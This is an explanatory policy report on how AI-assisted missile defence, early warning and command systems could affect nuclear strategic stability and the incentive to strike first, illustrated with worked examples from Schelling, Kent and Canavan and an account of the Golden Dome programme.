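# Automated AI-assisted defence, strategic stability and the incentive to strike first

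## What do strategic stability and automated defence mean?

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their arsenals. The idea developed in the 1950s, when American analysts began to worry that a surprise attack could catch a country's bombers and missiles on the ground. Automated defence is a newer and looser term for systems that detect, track or block an attack, with software doing much of the work that operators once did by hand. Military planners now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) in several of these systems. Such defences could affect strategic stability by making a nuclear-armed state, or its rival, more or less tempted to strike first in a crisis. Theorists have discussed this at length, but there is little evidence from practice because few of the systems are in service.

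### First strikes, second strikes and stability

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. This is narrower than first use. A state that fires one warhead to frighten its enemy into backing down has used nuclear weapons first but has not attempted a first strike. Attacks on weapons and command systems, rather than cities, are called counterforce.

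Much of this vocabulary goes back to a 1946 disagreement between Bernard Brodie and William Borden, which Michael Gerson recounts in the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a US Army War College essay collection. Brodie saw atomic bombs as a threat to cities and thought no victory would be worth the retaliation that followed. Borden expected each side to attack the other's nuclear forces first and leave the cities for later. Brodie's argument rests on what analysts now call second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Borden's is closer to damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war. A state can do this by destroying enemy weapons before launch or by intercepting them afterwards, which is how defences enter the argument about first strikes.

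The United States had no assured second strike for its first decade or so as a nuclear power. Thomas Schelling, the economist who worked out much of the theory, recalls in his foreword to the same book that a government committee reached this conclusion only in 1957. To fix the problem, the Air Force kept some bombers always in the air and gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, in favor of quick-launching missiles in hardened silos. The Navy put other missiles in submarines. The word "stable" came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance.

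*Golden Dome* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) divides strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability, also called first-strike stability, means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by enlarging its arsenal.

A posture can provide crisis stability without arms-race stability. Suppose a state keeps its missiles in a few silos whose positions its rival knows. Fearing that it could lose them all, it builds many mobile launchers and missile submarines. The rival can then no longer hope to destroy everything in one blow, and neither side has much to gain from striking first. But the rival also sees a growing arsenal, may read it as preparation for attack, and builds more weapons of its own. James Acton's chapter in Colby and Gerson describes a real case with some of the same features, in which worry about the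 survival of Soviet forces seems to have helped push Nikita Khrushchev into a major expansion of long-range missiles in 1962.

People have long disagreed about how broadly to define strategic stability. Acton reports three uses of the term identified by Edward Warner, a US negotiator on the New START arms treaty. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader use is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is a region or a world at peace. Governments often use the term without defining it, and Acton complains that Russian officials treat it as "diplomatic spackling paste".

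Some scholars prefer a broad definition. C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray, in another chapter, call a focus on nuclear arsenals archaic and point to alliances, economics and religious change. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's definition, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), falls in between. He calls a relationship stable when the parties see no need to start or escalate a war, so that any war that does come is deliberate. Acton's definition is the narrowest. He counts a crisis as unstable only when a state feels pressure to use nuclear weapons first because it fears that the other side is about to. Fear of attack, he argues, calls for forces and command links that can survive one, while a weak state's reliance on nuclear threats against a stronger conventional army calls for quite different remedies. Using one term for both problems obscures the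 choice between these remedies.

From here on, this report uses "strategic stability" in Warner's narrowest sense, which the Congressional Research Service also uses. Under the broad senses, every border war would count against a missile shield. Acton's definition is too narrow for studying defences because it excludes a state that strikes first out of confidence in its own shield, with no fear of imminent attack, which is one of the cases that most needs examining.

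### Four kinds of defence

A missile defence system has to detect a missile soon after launch, track it, tell real warheads from decoys and debris (known as discrimination), and send an interceptor to destroy it. Interceptors can be launched from land or ships, and some plans also place them in orbit as space-based interceptors. Defending cities limits harm to the population, while defending missile silos protects the weapons needed for a second strike. Golden Dome, the planned American homeland shield, has both aims. Richard Correll, then the nominee to command US nuclear forces, quoted the presidential order behind it in his replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. The order directs the programme to defend citizens and critical infrastructure and to guarantee a second-strike capability. Russia also has some missile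 defences to protect its nuclear deterrent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Some planners stretch the word "defence" to cover "left of launch" operations, which use cyber, electronic or physical attacks to disable missiles before launch. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, in The New Republic, traces the phrase to a 2014 memo between US Army and Navy chiefs. When the missiles carry nuclear warheads, such operations are hard to distinguish from counterforce.

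Satellites need protection because they watch for launches and carry messages to and from nuclear forces. Protecting them means noticing when another object comes too close, working out who controls it, and moving or shielding the satellite in time. Losing these satellites threatens leaders' ability to decide, even if it doesn't directly threaten people or warheads, because leaders may not know what is happening or may be unable to pass on an order. Conventional forces often depend on the same satellites. Sharing sensors, satellites or networks between nuclear and conventional forces is called entanglement, and it is dangerous because an attack on one force threatens the other.

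Cyber defence finds intruders in computer networks and shuts them out. The networks that matter most for strategic stability belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. US Cyber Command's listed tasks include hardening military systems and supporting Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Like satellite protection, cyber defence preserves a government's ability to decide. It also protects weapons, since a missile that cannot receive an order is of little use for retaliation.

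Early warning gives leaders time to disperse bombers, reach shelter or think, but it does not stop an attack. Satellites and radars detect a launch, and operators assess it and report to leaders. Some states also keep the option of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. Shanahan observes that the time for the whole decision may then shrink to minutes. Governments can also respond to the shortage of time through pre-delegation, which means authorising subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

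### Written rules and learned models

Automation is not new to any of these defences. Horowitz points out that many parts of the nuclear weapons infrastructure have been automatic since the 1960s. The older systems follow rules that a programmer has written, such as "if the sensor shows this, then do that".

The best-known case is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in case an attack cut off its leadership. By most accounts, the system would notify the General Staff when it detected a nuclear attack, then wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to spread the order. In the United States, a person had to start an Emergency Action Message, and the system then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field. Oko, the Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported an American attack in 1983,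 also used no machine learning. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be a malfunction and reported it as one.

A learned model uses patterns it extracts from many examples, labelled or unlabelled, instead of rules written by engineers. Given a new case, it produces an answer, often with a level of confidence. Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force in 2024. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Training lets the software find combinations of these measurements that an engineer writing fixed thresholds for each one might miss.

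A drawback of learned systems is that they depend on their training examples. Horowitz argues that because no large record of nuclear attacks exists, developers would have to train a system to warn of one on simulated data. The model may then go wrong when a real attack, or a real false alarm, looks different from the simulation. A written rule can also fail if its author overlooked a case, as the 1983 alarm showed, but an engineer can usually read the rule afterwards and see what went wrong, which is much harder with a large learned model.

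### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. If a human is in the loop, a person must approve each action. If a human is on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. If humans are out of the loop, the system acts with no person in a position to approve or stop it.

One American tender asked for software that could serve all three levels of human control. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, set a deadline of 24 September 2026 for offers to build a program that would combine radar, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* was to produce alerts for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". If the program flagged an object closing on a warning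 satellite, an analyst in the loop would have to confirm the alert before it went to commanders. An analyst on the loop would have a few seconds to withdraw the alert after it went out automatically. In an automated workflow, the software would pass the alert straight to another program, which would move the satellite, and people would find out later.

Real systems mix these arrangements. A president may be in the loop for the launch order yet depend on radar tracks that software sorted without human supervision. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they receive. Being in the loop also does not guarantee independent judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when better evidence contradicts it, can turn approval into a formality.

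### How far AI had gone by late 2026

In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he thought its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". In June 2026 Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The only nuclear work they named as continuing was on the cybersecurity of NC3. In November 2026 Agahi still described American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data and the military exploring what AI might add.

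Other accounts suggest more haste. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025) reports that Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command, wanted to use AI for better and faster decisions, with a human decision in the loop. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll, who by August 2026 was an admiral and in command, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems alongside modernising NC3. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he also said that AI is already present in conflict. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US arms control officials, describes AI as starting to "creep into" nuclear command and early warning. The New Republic draws on contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks to argue that AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal through left-of-launch operations.

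These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Left-of-launch targeting is a neighbouring system in Shanahan's sense, and a commander who speaks of integrating AI may mean in logistics, intelligence or warning. A contract shows that somebody is paying for a capability, but it doesn't show that a crew relies on it.

The public evidence on missile defence and space is mostly about procurement. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) lists partnerships between arms makers and AI firms, including Northrop Grumman with Camgian and BAE with Scale AI. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It gave as its reason that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping threat models current.

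Better evidence is hard to get, partly because of secrecy. Horowitz says AI integration is also at too early a stage to assess empirically. Shanahan argues that even with full access, no current model or simulation could capture the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis. That leaves exercises and war games, which he calls crucial but insufficient. Horowitz also remarks that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works, so two honest surveys of the same warning centre could disagree about how much AI it contains.

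The public record is also mostly about the United States, which publishes budgets, tenders and congressional testimony. For Russia, analysts have not settled how Perimeter worked or whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

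## How can a defence make a first strike more tempting?

Although interceptors are used only after someone else has fired, a missile shield can make a first strike more tempting if its owner also has missiles that can destroy the opponent's weapons before launch. A shield too small to stop a full attack may still stop the weapons the opponent has left after a first strike. The owner would then suffer far less by attacking first than by waiting. The opponent can work this out too, and may decide to strike before the owner does.

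### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a short paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could push two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. The chapter version, in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), opens with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The homeowner knows this and so has a reason to fire first, the burglar knows that too, and so on.

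Schelling modelled the problem as a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Since peace is the best outcome for both, two players who trust each other's judgement will not attack. He then gave each player some chance of attacking regardless, through irrationality, a mistake or a secret preference for war. If that chance is 20 percent on each side, planning to hold back is worth 0.64 and attacking a player who plans to hold back is worth 0.4, so both hold back. Above 50 percent, attacking is worth more, so both attack. At 80 percent, for example, attacking is worth 0.1 and planning to hold back only 0.04.

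So between calculating players, the chance of war either stays at the level of the outside risk or jumps to certainty. The fear does not build up step by step, although the burglar story suggests it should. To get a spiral, Schelling had to add something else. One possibility is nervousness, where each man's fright makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the other more. Another is an imperfect warning system. A state that expects an attack will accept weaker evidence of one, so it is more likely to "retaliate" against a false alarm. Its opponent then has reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

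A shield can make a player switch from waiting to attacking at a lower risk of being attacked. In Schelling's general rule, the decision depends on two possible mistakes: attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful, and waiting for one who then attacks. With his original numbers, each mistake lowers the player's payoff by 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that a shield weakens retaliation and so raises the value of a successful surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.8, with the other values unchanged. Attacking a peaceful opponent then lowers the payoff by only 0.2, and the player switches when the chance of the opponent attacking reaches about 29 percent instead of 50.

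The shield's owner can lose from this even if it doesn't want to attack, because the opponent will expect it to strike sooner. Schelling saw that a side may gain by visibly giving up some of its ability to surprise the other. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### Going first against going second

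Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who joined RAND after he retired, thought that the usual assessments of deterrence left out this mutual fear. Analysts compared what the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with what it would suffer if peace continued, which was nothing. In his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent argues that leaders in a deep crisis would instead compare what they would suffer by going first with what they would suffer by going second, the latter multiplied by the probability that the other side attacks.

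Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler turned this idea into an index. They began by defining the cost of a nuclear war to one side:

C = D(self) + λ × (1 − D(other))

Here D is the fraction of what a country values that the war destroys. For the Soviet Union, the things counted were its population, war industries, leadership and the forces it could send abroad. The second term adds to a state's cost when it fails to damage its enemy. Kent set λ at 0.3 because he assumed that leaders care more about their own losses, though the method works with other weights. If each side destroys 70 percent of the other, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The cost can never fall below zero, so no state gains from war in this model, and it reaches zero only if a state escapes all damage and destroys its enemy completely.

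To find D, Kent's team modelled a first strike that attacked targets in order of return: missile submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. Each side could then fire its remaining weapons at the other's homeland. The team calculated the damage from these weapons using a curve that flattens as their number rises, since the first warheads hit the most valuable targets. They estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 percent of what the United States valued but only about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American people and industry were more concentrated.

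The index multiplies two ratios, one for each side:

Index = (C first ÷ C second) for the United States × (C first ÷ C second) for the Soviet Union

In another example with made-up numbers, two states are identical, and whichever strikes first loses 50 percent of what it values and destroys 70 percent of what the other values. The cost of going first is 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.59, and the cost of going second is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.85. Each state's ratio is about 0.69, so the index is about 0.48. An index of 1 means neither side does better by going first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could escape all cost by doing so. Kent mostly used the index to compare one set of forces with another, and did not treat a single score as a measure of how dangerous the world was.

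Without defences, the superpowers of the 1980s looked fairly safe by this standard. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than their number. Cutting arsenals could even reduce stability if the cuts fell on the forces most likely to survive a first strike. Kent also concluded that sending submarines to sea early in a crisis would calm it, although most people would see that as preparation for war.

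### A worked example

The effect of a shield is easiest to see by counting only warheads. In a hypothetical example, a state faces an opponent with 1,000 warheads. If the state strikes first, it destroys 800 and the opponent retaliates with the remaining 200. If it waits and the opponent attacks, all 1,000 arrive. The ratio of warheads arriving in the first case to those arriving in the second is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.20.

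Interceptors that can stop 150 warheads would cut the number reaching the state from 200 to 50 if it strikes first, and from 1,000 to 850 if it waits. The ratio of warheads arriving after a first strike to those arriving after waiting would drop from 0.2 to about 0.06 (50 ÷ 850).

Let N be the opponent's warheads, s the share that survives a first strike, and D the number that the interceptors can stop. Then

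r = (sN − D) ÷ (N − D)

If a first strike would destroy some of the opponent's weapons, r falls as D rises, until D reaches sN and no retaliation gets through. This happens because subtracting the same number from a small quantity and a large one reduces the small one by a greater proportion.

If damage is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, then by Kent's method a state can expect less damage from striking first than from waiting once the probability of an enemy attack exceeds r. Without the shield, the state's leaders would have to think an attack more than 20 percent likely before a first strike made sense on these terms, but with it about 6 percent is enough.

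The shield increases the advantage of going first in absolute terms as well as in ratio, even though going first spares the state 800 warheads with or without it. This is because each additional warhead does less damage than the last, so the shield prevents more damage when fewer warheads arrive. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, models damage as 1 − e^(−w/1000), where w is the number of warheads that arrive and 1,000 is roughly the number of valuable targets, such as ports and airfields. On that curve, the shield saves the state about 13 percentage points of damage if it strikes first and only 6 if it waits. The absolute advantage of going first therefore grows from 45 points of damage to 52, and the break-even probability falls from about 29 percent to 9.

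### What would change the result

Three changes to the example show how much depends on the opponent's forces and on what the interceptors protect.

| Illustrative case | Arrivals after striking first | Arrivals after waiting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 survivors, no shield | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 200 survivors, shield stops 150 | 50 | 850 | 0.06 |
| 600 survivors, no shield | 600 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
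| 600 survivors, shield stops 150 | 450 | 850 | 0.53 |
| 200 survivors, shield stops 75 percent | 50 | 250 | 0.20 |
| Opponent's interceptors save 300 more warheads, shield stops 150 | 350 | 850 | 0.41 |

An opponent with 600 surviving warheads has much less to fear from the same shield. The ratio falls only from 0.60 to 0.53, and 450 would still arrive. A state can therefore respond to a shield by hiding its missiles or moving them to submarines, without necessarily building more.

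A shield that stops a fixed fraction of incoming warheads reduces the number that land by the same proportion whether a government strikes first or waits. If it stops three quarters of them, the 200 that would land after striking first become 50, and the 1,000 that would land after waiting become 250. Waiting then means 200 more warheads land, rather than 800, so a frightened government has less reason to rush. But a leader who wanted war for other reasons might find 50 easier to accept than 200.

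Real shields are likely to behave in both ways, because interceptors run out. Suppose the state has 400 interceptors, fires one at each incoming warhead, and each works three times in four. It would stop 150 of 200 retaliating warheads, leaving 50. Against 1,000, it would stop 300 before running out, so 700 would arrive. The ratio of 50 to 700 is about 0.07, almost as low as with the original shield. Better discrimination, which developers hope to get from AI, would make each interceptor more likely to work but would not increase their number.

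The effect reverses when the opponent's interceptors guard its own missiles. If they save another 300 warheads from the first strike, 500 survive. Even with the state's own defence in place, 350 of those arrive and the ratio is 0.41, twice what it was before either side built a defence.

Schelling made the same distinction between defending people and defending weapons. He wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that measures against surprise attack aim first at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". A retaliatory weapon that can hurt people but can't destroy the other side's forces gives its owner no reason to strike first. 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving. An air defence with a 50 percent chance of saving Chicago from one large bomb offered little comfort, but hardened shelters and bombers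 kept in the air could preserve the means of retaliation. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) raised the possibility that antimissile defences at missile sites would make retaliatory forces less vulnerable, in which case both superpowers might have reason to welcome them.

The distinction between defending cities and defending missiles is harder to keep when one system, like Golden Dome, is meant to do both. A rival cannot tell which of them a long-range interceptor would protect in a war, so it has to plan for both.

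### Small and large defences

The same logic appears on a larger scale in the work that Kent began after Ronald Reagan proposed a nationwide missile defence in 1983. He and Randall DeValk measured a shield by the number of warheads it could stop. If a shield can stop everything the opponent has, its owner has "assured survival" and does not need to strike first. If it can stop only the retaliation that follows its owner's first strike, the owner has "conditional survival", meaning that it survives if it strikes first but may not otherwise. In the formula above, this applies when D is at least sN but less than N.

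Kent's memoir gives an example in which the two superpowers have identical shields, each able to stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union attacks first with 5,000 warheads accurate enough to destroy missile silos, and 1,200 get through. They cut the American land-based force from 2,000 warheads to 800. With 3,000 more at sea, the United States can fire back 3,800, and the Soviet shield stops them all. If Moscow had waited, an American attack with all 5,000 warheads would have put 1,200 through. The American shield gives the United States no such benefit from striking first, because it has only 1,500 warheads that can destroy silos. The Soviet shield stops all of these, and 3,200 of the 7,000 Soviet warheads reach the United States in reply.

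So equal defences gave the side with more counterforce weapons, and fewer enemy warheads to face, a stronger incentive to strike first. The example leaves out bombers, which gave the United States another way to retaliate.

Kent and Thaler ran their index for different sizes of missile shield, using the forces of about 1989, and found that medium-sized shields were the most dangerous. The score was fairly high when neither side had defences, and also high when both had very large ones, since neither would suffer much whoever struck first. But when the American shield could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one 2,000 to 5,000, the score fell into what Kent called a "sinkhole", because each side could limit its losses substantially by attacking first. Kent recalls that a senior official in Reagan's missile defence programme said "This is where we want to be" while pointing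 near the bottom of the sinkhole on a chart Kent had shown him.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide defence by either superpower would generally erode stability if it competed with the other's missiles. They thought small defences might let both countries stop an accidental launch, an unauthorised launch or an attack by a third country without threatening each other's retaliation, but the first phase of the American programme seemed too large for that. If both sides moved to very large defences, they would need to keep effective bombers, which could still retaliate when missiles could not get through.

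Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, were somewhat more hopeful about such a move. They thought the United States could reach assured survival against missiles without passing through a dangerous period, provided that the defences could survive an attack. They considered a safe transition less likely if an opponent could disable the defences at the start of a war, as it might with interceptors in orbit, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy missile silos without protecting their own forces.

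The index also came out high when only one side had a very large shield. The protected country would suffer little whether it went first or second, and the unprotected one would suffer badly either way, so neither gained much from going first. Yet the protected country could attack at little risk to itself. Kent's ratio compares going first with going second, and doesn't compare either with peace. It therefore reflects the incentive to attack out of fear, but can miss the danger that a state will attack because it is confident in its shield. A high score for a one-sided defence should reassure the unprotected country only if it has other reasons to trust its rival.

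### Would leaders reason this way?

Paul Davis, another RAND analyst, doubted the assumption used so far, that leaders weigh costs and probabilities. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), he tried to understand how someone in charge of nuclear weapons might actually decide to launch a first strike. He wrote short stories that ended in such a decision, drawing on history, war games, fiction and talks with nuclear planners. He then checked the stories against psychological research and arranged their lines of reasoning in a tree.

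Most paths in the tree involved desperation and fatalism, with a leader coming to believe that total war is inevitable and imminent, or that the enemy will almost certainly strike first. People under such stress may fixate on the best or worst case and lose sight of what is likely. They may also exaggerate the strengths of one option and the weaknesses of the others to make the choice easier. Davis thought analysts usually gave too much weight to the vulnerability of weapons and too little to these habits of mind. He also saw reasons for optimism, since political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, often seek a range of advice, and care enormously about preventing the destruction of even a small part of their homeland.

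Davis's account weakens the arithmetic, but a shield could still make a first strike more tempting. He recommended that officials be told constantly that no first strike could save their country, to remind them that they have little to gain by going first. A shield gives them an argument against this. A leader desperate for any chance of survival might seize on the claim that only 50 warheads would get through, without asking where the number came from. Davis's model can't settle how often this would happen. He acknowledged that nobody can validate such models empirically, and offered his as a way of laying out plausible reasoning.

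The argument for striking first also weakens if a few nuclear explosions are enough to deter. Canavan's curve was based on a thousand military and economic targets. Suppose instead that leaders care mainly about a handful of great cities, so that the constant in the formula is 10 and not 1,000. Fifty arriving warheads then destroy more than 99 percent of what they value, and 850 destroy practically all of it. The shield changes almost nothing, and a first strike makes sense only if an enemy attack is nearly certain. Much of the disagreement over missile defence is about which curve better matches how leaders see these losses. A president who would accept 50 ruined cities to avoid losing the whole country has more reason to strike first than one who regards both as the end, and nobody knows in advance which kind will be in office.

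Each side's beliefs about a defence may matter as much as how well it works. The owner may doubt the system after seeing failed tests, but its rival has to plan for the possibility that it works, and may therefore fear an attack that the owner isn't considering. In Schelling's terms, this fear is enough to create danger, because each side acts on its estimate of what the other will do. In Canavan's model, a state strikes when it thinks its opponent is about to find a first strike worthwhile, to avoid the heavy cost of going second. As he points out, the state cannot measure its opponent's costs or aims precisely, so it may well misjudge the moment.

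Canavan also found a source of restraint that Kent's index leaves out, which is that neither side can be sure of striking first in most crises. He modelled two equal states without defences, each with 250 survivable missiles and 500 vulnerable ones carrying five warheads apiece. The cost to a state was 0.33 if it went first, 0.38 if it did nothing and 0.74 if it went second. A state certain of going first would therefore gain by attacking. A state with an even chance of going first or second faced an average cost of about 0.54 and would do better to avoid the confrontation. It would have to be about 88 percent sure of going first before attacking became the better choice. If a shield lowered the cost of going first to 0.20 and changed nothing else, 67 percent would be enough. The 67 percent figure is an illustration based on Canavan's model, not a result he calculated.

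### The case that defences steady a crisis

Supporters of missile defence worry less that the shield's owner will strike first than that an opponent will strike the owner. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argues that defences would deny the Soviet Union a disarming first strike and make attacks on nuclear forces and command centres risky. This argument relies on the same military habit that makes shields frightening, assuming that the other side's equipment works. A Soviet planner who overestimated the American shield would become more cautious, which helps in a crisis.

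The argument is strongest for limited strikes. Suppose an attacker wants to destroy 20 command posts and bomber bases with one warhead each and needs to hit them all. If a shield stops one warhead in ten at random, the chance that all 20 get through is only about 12 percent. If it stops half, the chance is about one in a million. A mediocre shield can therefore ruin a plan that needs every warhead to get through. Sending two warheads to each target raises the chance of hitting them all to about 82 percent against the weaker shield, but only 0.3 percent against the stronger one. As the attacker adds warheads, the strike soon stops being limited, and the attacker has to expect full retaliation.

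This is consistent with Kent and Thaler, because a shield that spoils an opponent's small attack can also absorb the opponent's retaliation after a first strike has weakened it. Which effect matters more depends on how many of the opponent's weapons would survive a first strike and on whether the shield's owner can launch one. The United States of the 1980s had both a shield and counterforce weapons. A country with a shield but no counterforce weapons gets most of the stabilising effect and poses little of the threat.

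Some strategists would reply that the threat of a first strike is useful. Builder (1978), in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, rejected the common belief that counterforce weapons are destabilising and wanted the United States to have a credible first-strike option because he thought it would deter conflict. Kent accepted that reducing the threat could conflict with protecting allies. The United States had promised to defend its European allies, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and the promise was more believable if America could limit the damage to itself. Davis thought people exaggerated this problem. He argued that, as long as neither side could disarm the other, the promise depended much more on a president's willingness to strike at all than on the size or details of the strike. If he is right, a shield that cannot stop a full retaliation protects allies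 less than its supporters hope, while still giving the opponent reason to fear a first strike.

The case for a thin defence looks better, since Kent and Thaler's results allow for one. In the worked example, a shield that stops 20 warheads lowers the ratio only from 0.20 to 0.18, and it could still stop an accidental launch. But whether a shield is thin depends on the size of the retaliation it would face. Against a country with only 20 warheads left after a first strike, the same interceptors could stop them all. When Canavan added a third, weaker state to his model, he found that the strong side had an incentive to strike it when it could, and the weak side had an incentive to strike before that happened.

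## Could AI make missile defence strong enough to stop retaliation?

Golden Dome was planned as a defence against all adversaries, but the Pentagon is building a more limited one first. Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which includes Russia and China as well as North Korea. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, set a narrower goal in September 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) quotes him as giving priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack tries to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off, before they can order a response.

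Stopping a large nuclear power's retaliation would be far harder. AI could help by making each interceptor more effective, or by finding some of the opponent's weapons before launch so that fewer take off. It can do much less about the number of interceptors or their distance from a missile at launch.

### The programme in late 2026

El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* describes Guetlein's two-stage plan. Epic 1, due by 2028, upgrades and connects systems the military already runs. Epic 2, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons, quantum technology and new sensors and communications. The Pentagon has not published the full design.

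The Congressional Budget Office had to devise its own system to estimate what broadly meeting the executive order would cost. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) describes four layers of interceptors. Satellites would attack missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. Long-range interceptors on the ground would attack warheads in space, and a lower surface layer and regional sites would try to catch what remained. Battle-management software would coordinate the layers, though each could operate alone if it lost contact with national command.

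CBO put the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten. The two estimates probably cover different systems, and outsiders can't reconcile them because the Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings. Without interceptors in orbit, CBO's total would fall to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reports. Guetlein has told lawmakers that he won't put these interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces a long series of earlier plans that didn't reach production, going back to an Air Force programme of 1961.

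Twelve companies are competing to develop these orbital interceptors for the Space Force, in a contest with four milestones and up to $3.2 billion in awards. At the first milestone, companies moved data from sensors to interceptors and showed that their propulsion worked, although they did not all have to demonstrate the same things. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that all 12 had passed. But Bloomberg reported on 30 November, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, that Pentagon officials had dropped five firms from parts of the contest because they did not perform well enough at that milestone. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems were removed from the group writing software to control the satellites, though SpaceX is still in the hardware contest. Both accounts may be true if a firm could complete the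 tests and still score too low to continue.

Flight tests begin in 2027. To pass the second milestone, a team must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is considerably easier than hitting a missile. A team that passes will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will receive another $40 million.

Funding problems may slow the programme more than engineering problems. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026. The administration wanted roughly $17.5 billion more for the 2027 fiscal year, nearly all of it through a separate party-line bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators instead offered $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget. According to UA.News' *White House seeks additional agency funding from Congress*, the White House then asked for $5 billion a year in a stopgap bill due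 by 11 December and warned that production would otherwise stop. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* also lists $32 billion for additional interceptors of all kinds and $170 million for air and missile defence software. Other budget lines also pay for software, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much more goes to hardware.

### What AI could do at each step

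An interception begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine. Machine-learning software might distinguish a dim or unfamiliar plume from a fire or a sunlit cloud seconds sooner than fixed thresholds would, but it cannot detect the missile before the engine ignites.

Sensors then track the missile and predict its path. Once the engine cuts out, the missile cools and becomes harder for satellites to follow, so radars take over, each covering only part of the flight. Learned models might do well at matching detections from different sensors, especially when dozens of objects fly close together, but they still need a sensor in the right place and a link to carry the data. The Space Force has been buying both. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports awards to SpaceX of $4.16 billion for satellites that track airborne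 targets and $2.29 billion for a space data network.

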